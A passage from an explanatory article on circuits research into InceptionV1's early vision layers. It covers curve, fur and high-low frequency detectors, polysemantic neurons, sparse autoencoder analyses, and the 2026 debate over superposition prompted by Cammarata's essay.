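|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 | A Gabor filter, if the dark side of the edge is on the correct side |
| conv2d1 | 11 | A complex Gabor, whichever side is dark |
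| conv2d2 | 19 | A detector for a short line or a tiny curve |
| mixed3a | 59 | An early curve detector |
| mixed3b | 91 | A full curve detector, or a circle detector if the clock is small |
| mixed4a | 171 | A large circle detector |

From conv2d2 on, the steps are similar. The grid of weights between an early curve detector and a full one in the same orientation contains a curve of positive numbers. The early detector excites the later one wherever it finds a small piece along that curve that bends the same way. Straight pieces also excite the later neuron where they lie along the curve's tangent, the straight line that touches the curve at that point.

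A neuron that mostly adds up vertical pieces will respond somewhat to both "(" and ")", because the middle of each is nearly vertical. *Curve Detectors* calls the weaker, unwanted response an "echo" and finds it in the curve detectors of conv2d2 and mixed3a. The echo is gone by mixed3b. Olah and colleagues found from the weights that early curve detectors inhibit a full curve detector of the opposite orientation at every point along its arc, which may explain why the echo disappears.

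The full curve detectors respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. A circle of that radius is about 120 pixels across, too wide for mixed3b's 91-pixel window, so a neuron in that layer can respond to only part of it. The network builds large circles one layer later, in mixed4a, from the curves in mixed3b. Mixed3b builds medium-sized shapes from the curves in mixed3a.

Those shapes include circles, spirals, S-shapes, divots and what the authors call "evolutes". They differ mainly in where each curve goes. A circle and an evolute use the same four arcs in different places:

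```
 Circle          Evolute

    ∩               ∪
  (   )           )   (
    ∪               ∩
```

The arcs in a circle curve around its center, while those in an evolute face away from it. The term "evolute" comes from geometry, where the evolute of an ellipse is a four-pointed star whose sides bow inward. An S-shape has an arc like "(" above one like ")", and the arcs in a spiral tighten toward the center. A divot is a sharp curve that sticks out, like a small bump on an outline.

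These sketches leave out a lot, and Olah and colleagues offered their own drawings of the arrangement only as a way to think about it. But they found the same pattern at several sizes. The arrangement that combines small curves into a small circle also combines large curves into a large one, and medium and large evolutes also share a pattern.

### Parted fur

Some of mixed3b's neurons, called oriented fur detectors, detect fur that parts, like hair on a person's head. Their inputs are "fur precursors", neurons in mixed3a that respond to fur-like texture running in one direction.

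The circuit places precursors with different directions on different sides, so that the strands converge. For a part in the fur at the top of the window, strands that slant like "/" would count as evidence on the left, and strands that slant like "\" would count on the right. Fur that all lies in one direction matches only half of this pattern. The same precursors in other positions give a detector for a part that points sideways or down.

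The authors thought this circuit, which may seem strange in such an early layer, was probably specific to ImageNet's focus on dogs. To tell a terrier from a spaniel, a network has to find the parts of a furry animal that often has no sharp internal edges. The direction of the fur could help, because it changes over the muzzle, between the eyes and down the chest.

The explanation about dogs is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Olah and colleagues trained a second network in which half of the neurons were designed to come in 16 rotated copies, and it also developed oriented fur detectors, along with curve, boundary and divot detectors. The fur detectors are therefore less likely to be an accident of one training run. But the second network also learned from ImageNet, so this result doesn't test whether dogs are the reason. A better test would be to look for the same kinds of neurons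 in a network trained on photographs without animals.

### Neurons that resist sorting

Mixed3b has boundary detectors and crude detectors for small heads, which hardly count as low-level vision, but it also has color center-surround neurons much like those two layers earlier. The authors couldn't describe many of the neurons between these extremes well in either low-level or higher-level terms. Some seem to be on the way to detecting a particular part of an animal's body but still respond to many other things. They can't be summed up briefly in terms of edges, curves or textures, and calling one a "leg detector" would overstate how specific it is.

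Part of the trouble may be that the network passes gradually from shapes to objects, while the catalog's families need definite labels. For example, neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. Photographs from the dataset explained the extra responses. According to *Curve Detectors*, the neuron responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so it is better to think of it as a detector for tilted circles.

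Other neurons may not detect any single feature. Deeper in InceptionV1, one neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and feature visualization reveals nothing that the three have in common. Such polysemantic neurons also make the weights much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single connection between them represents 25 possible relationships.

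It is hard to tell by eye whether a puzzling mixed3b neuron is half-formed, polysemantic, or a detector for something no one has recognized yet, such as a tilted circle. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later found that at least some of the puzzling neurons in early vision have a clear role in combination with others.

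## What did later research build on the catalog, and what did it correct?

Later articles in the Circuits thread tested single families from the catalog much more thoroughly, beginning with the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to spend a week on these but spent months, and published the first results later in 2020 as *Curve Detectors*.

### Testing one curve detector

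Several of the tests required a lot of manual work, so the researchers concentrated on neuron 379. Because the top-ranked images would have shown only its rare strong activations, Cammarata sampled a fixed number of images from each interval of activation. He sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron, using four labels: a curve near the preferred orientation, an imperfect curve, a curve more than 45 degrees off, and no curve.

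When the neuron fired strongly, the image reliably contained a curve, but many of the weaker activations came from images that Cammarata had not labeled as curves. To measure how much these weaker activations contributed to the neuron's output, the researchers multiplied each activation value by how often it occurred. For example, a hypothetical activation of 10 that occurs 5% of the time adds 0.5 to the neuron's average output, while one of 200 that occurs 1% of the time adds 2. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

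The researchers attributed the remaining 45% to labeling mistakes and noisy images. As evidence, they made pictures of the mixed3a neurons that had activated neuron 379 in each image, and many showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But many of those mixed3a neurons detect lines and curves, so pictures made from them will tend to look curved anyway.

Drawn curves gave a cleaner test because the researchers could control the angle and radius. Some simple drawings activated neuron 379 as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Color and lighting made little difference. The neuron also responded to sharp angles when one side lay along the tangent of the curve it detects, and its response grew as the corner became rounder, as expected of a curve detector.

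The tests also produced two odd results. A barely visible change in a drawing's angle or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations. Curve detectors also respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers had several possible explanations for this but didn't favor any of them.

When the researchers plotted the ten neurons' responses by angle, they found two large gaps and some smaller ones, although the neurons together were supposed to cover every orientation. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, partly fill these gaps.

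### Rebuilding a circuit by hand

*Curve Circuits* examined how the network computes these responses. Cammarata and his colleagues traced the weights from lines and edges up to the full curve detectors, then used the main ideas of the learned circuit to set the weights of a new network by hand, without training. The new network's neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the learned ones do over a range of radii and orientations.

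Writing a network from the researchers' account is a harder test than tracing weights, because the network should have failed if they had misunderstood something essential about how the pieces combine. But it succeeded on drawings, which are easier than photographs full of texture, shadow and clutter.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* similarly studied the fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to a border between fine and coarse detail. The researchers drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the angle of the border and the ratio between the patterns' frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered all 360 degrees.

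They also checked that these detectors really share two groups of inputs, one for fine textures and one for coarse. For a detector j, they approximated the weight from earlier neuron i at position p as

W(j, p, i) ≈ s₁(j, p) · c₁(i) + s₂(j, p) · c₂(i).

The values c₁ and c₂ measure how much each earlier neuron belongs to each group. They can't be negative, and they are the same for every detector. The values s₁ and s₂ specify where in the window each group excites or inhibits a particular detector. The researchers let the computer find the groups. One group's visualization showed fine texture, and the other's showed coarse texture. Tests with drawn textures confirmed this, as each group responded to its own range of frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation.

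The same method also found a fine group and a coarse group in AlexNet, which has no bottleneck like the one before mixed3a that might have made InceptionV1's two groups so distinct.

### Do the same families appear elsewhere?

A family of neurons found in only one network might be an accident of that network's training, or of how one team studied it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports neurons similar to InceptionV1's in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and the residual network ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through their networks.

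In December 2019, before the catalog came out, *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, by a separate team, Entezari and Bair, described neurons in AlexNet similar to the catalog's high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond to a boundary between a blurred region and a sharp one. The study followed up on the discovery that some neurons in the macaque visual cortex prefer blurred shapes.

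Entezari and Bair first showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur. Only seven of the 256 neurons in its second convolutional layer met their strict criterion for preferring blur, and only one of them detected a blur boundary. The test was badly suited to finding blur-boundary detectors, because blurring the whole image strengthens the response to one side of the receptive field and weakens the response to the other. So the researchers looked at the photographs that most excited and most suppressed each neuron, and judged that 36 neurons mainly detect blur boundaries and another 16 do so as a secondary role.

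Those 36 are 14% of the layer, while the fifteen high-low frequency detectors are about 6% of mixed3a, which also has 256 neurons. The difference may come partly from looser sorting by Entezari and Bair, whose category included a neuron that prefers small red objects next to a plain whitish area. Still, two teams using different methods found neurons that respond to the same unusual pattern, so the family is unlikely to be imaginary.

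The reason the family recurs is harder to establish. All these networks were trained on ImageNet, which has many photographs of a sharp bird in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also mentions an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, but reports only candidate detectors there, in three orientations. The training photographs may therefore explain the detectors as well as a general property of vision would.

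InceptionV1's structure provides another check on the curve family. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found that mixed3b's curve detectors are concentrated in the branch with 5×5 filters, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* recounts. That branch has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons, so an even spread would put about two of the ten curve detectors there. The catalog groups neurons by what they detect, and in this case the grouping corresponds to a division built into the network. One possible reason is that a larger filter can compare pieces of a curve that are farther apart.

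### When a feature has no neuron of its own

All of this work treated the neuron as the basic unit. The main obstacle to further progress was polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars. The leading explanation for them was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature.

Four neurons, for example, can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair. Each neuron then belongs to three pairs, so it looks polysemantic on its own, but each pair still has one meaning. Superposition like this works only for features that rarely occur together. If one feature activates neurons 1 and 2 while another activates 3 and 4, all four are active, just as they would be if the features for 1 and 3 and for 2 and 4 occurred together.

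Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other possibilities. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose one feature raises the values of two neurons, and another raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons respond to both features, but this isn't superposition because there are only as many features as neurons.

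### Filling the gaps between curve detectors

In 2024, Liv Gorton went back to the catalog's five layers with sparse autoencoders, which researchers had been using to find features in language models. If x is the list of a layer's neuron activations at one position in an image, a sparse autoencoder rewrites it as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here b is a fixed baseline, dᵢ is the pattern of neuron activity that stands for feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. Training reduces

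(error in the rewritten x)² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The second term penalizes using many features at once, and a larger λ makes the penalty stronger. Gorton allowed twice as many features as neurons in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in the mixed layers. Because the researcher picks these numbers, we can't infer how many features the network has from the size of the resulting set.

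The autoencoders were trained on the network's activity in response to its own training photographs, sampled at ten positions per image. Before training them, Gorton had to fix a widely available copy of InceptionV1. It handled one normalization step slightly differently from the original, which significantly changed the network's behavior.

The clearest result fills some of the gaps that *Curve Detectors* had left. On the same kind of drawn curves, some of the new features matched the known curve neurons, and others responded at orientations that no single neuron covers. So the network carries information about at least some of the missing curves, spread over several neurons.

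Gorton also split up individual neurons:

| Neuron | How the catalog or Gorton described it | Main features after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d1, 44 | Unsorted in the catalog | Brightness gradients at several angles, color contrast, complex Gabors |
| mixed3b, 376 | Boundary detector that prefers fur on one side | A general boundary and a fur boundary, both at the same angle |
| mixed3b, 359 | Double curve detector | Two single curves and a double curve |

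The leftover double curve in the last row could mean that the network uses the two curves as one feature. Gorton suspected that it was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more with larger values of the penalty coefficient λ. The double curve became weaker and the single curves became stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a larger penalty favors describing each image with one feature instead of two, regardless of how later layers use those features.

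These findings add to the catalog more than they contradict it. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" had left neuron 44 unsorted and had already described neuron 359 as probably polysemantic. Examining neurons one at a time could not have revealed a curve detector that exists only as a combination of neurons.

Gorton called the work a very early report and presented selected examples, so it gives no estimate of how many of the 1,056 neurons would split this way. In the mixed layers, the autoencoders covered only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a (128 neurons) and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b (96 neurons). Including the first three layers, they covered 544 neurons, just over half of the catalog.

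In a later autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b, many features seemed to be spread across branches, although Gorton had expected each to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, as *Branch Specialization* would suggest. The features from the single-branch autoencoders are still valid, but those autoencoders would have missed some features that need neurons from several branches.

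### Was superposition the wrong explanation?

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who co-wrote the catalog, rejects superposition as an explanation for InceptionV1, arguing that flaws in the network's design made its late layers messy and that weak tools made them look worse. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

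The main evidence is a new version of the network. When the team first studied InceptionV1, it found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata kept the network's size and training photographs the same but added architectural changes that help deep layers learn, and he found 99–100% of the new last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. They did not mix unrelated things together, which one might expect if a shortage of neurons had made the original's last layer hard to interpret.

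This is good evidence that a network of InceptionV1's size doesn't need to mix unrelated concepts in its last layer. It is less direct evidence about the original network, because the legible neurons are in a different network with different weights. The 99–100% figure also doesn't apply to early vision, where "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" had already found most neurons understandable. The result does fit with the article's earlier guess that the messy filters in conv2d0 came from poor training, and with the cleaner filters in a later version that used batch normalization.

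Cammarata also withdraws the best-known example of superposition in the Circuits work. *Zoom In* had shown a car detector that excited a group of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, so that later neurons could read it. He now says that nothing reads that combination. He has also changed his mind about the neuron for cats and cars. He thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Both examples come from layers beyond the five in the catalog.

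A more general part of the argument could apply to early vision. Cammarata retrained the original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find as they developed. They seemed to begin detecting things related to what they already detected, which he calls "recursive generalization". He gives the example of a neuron in a language model that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

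Some of Gorton's cases could fit this description. A boundary detector with a preference for fur might be a general boundary detector with an offshoot, and all the features in neuron 44 involve changes in brightness or color. The curves in the gaps are harder to explain this way because the evidence for them is a combination of neurons that tracks one specific angle. However, Gorton relied mainly on images that activate the features, which show that the information is present but not that later neurons use it. Tracing the weights from those combinations into mixed4a would test whether later neurons use the missing curves, the same question Cammarata raised about the car circuit.

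### Replies about language models

Much of the argument since October has been about a different part of Cammarata's essay, his estimate that about 90% of the neurons in a modern language model have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. The same news summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata conceded that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. This question also applies to early vision, since Gorton's missing curves are such combinations.

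inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, offered measurements. The test counts how many neurons a language model must keep active for each token (a word or part of one) if its prediction error may rise by only 2.9%. Across 23 models, larger ones in the same family generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This is a reason to doubt that language models will be simple to explain in full. It doesn't test what any single neuron means, and it has no direct bearing on the labels in the catalog.

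Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. Linsefors expects something like superposition in a language model's residual stream, the shared set of values that each layer reads and adds to, because the need for compression is greatest there. Linsefors doesn't expect it in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, but if the same reasoning holds for image networks, its bottleneck channels would be a natural place to look for superposition in early vision.
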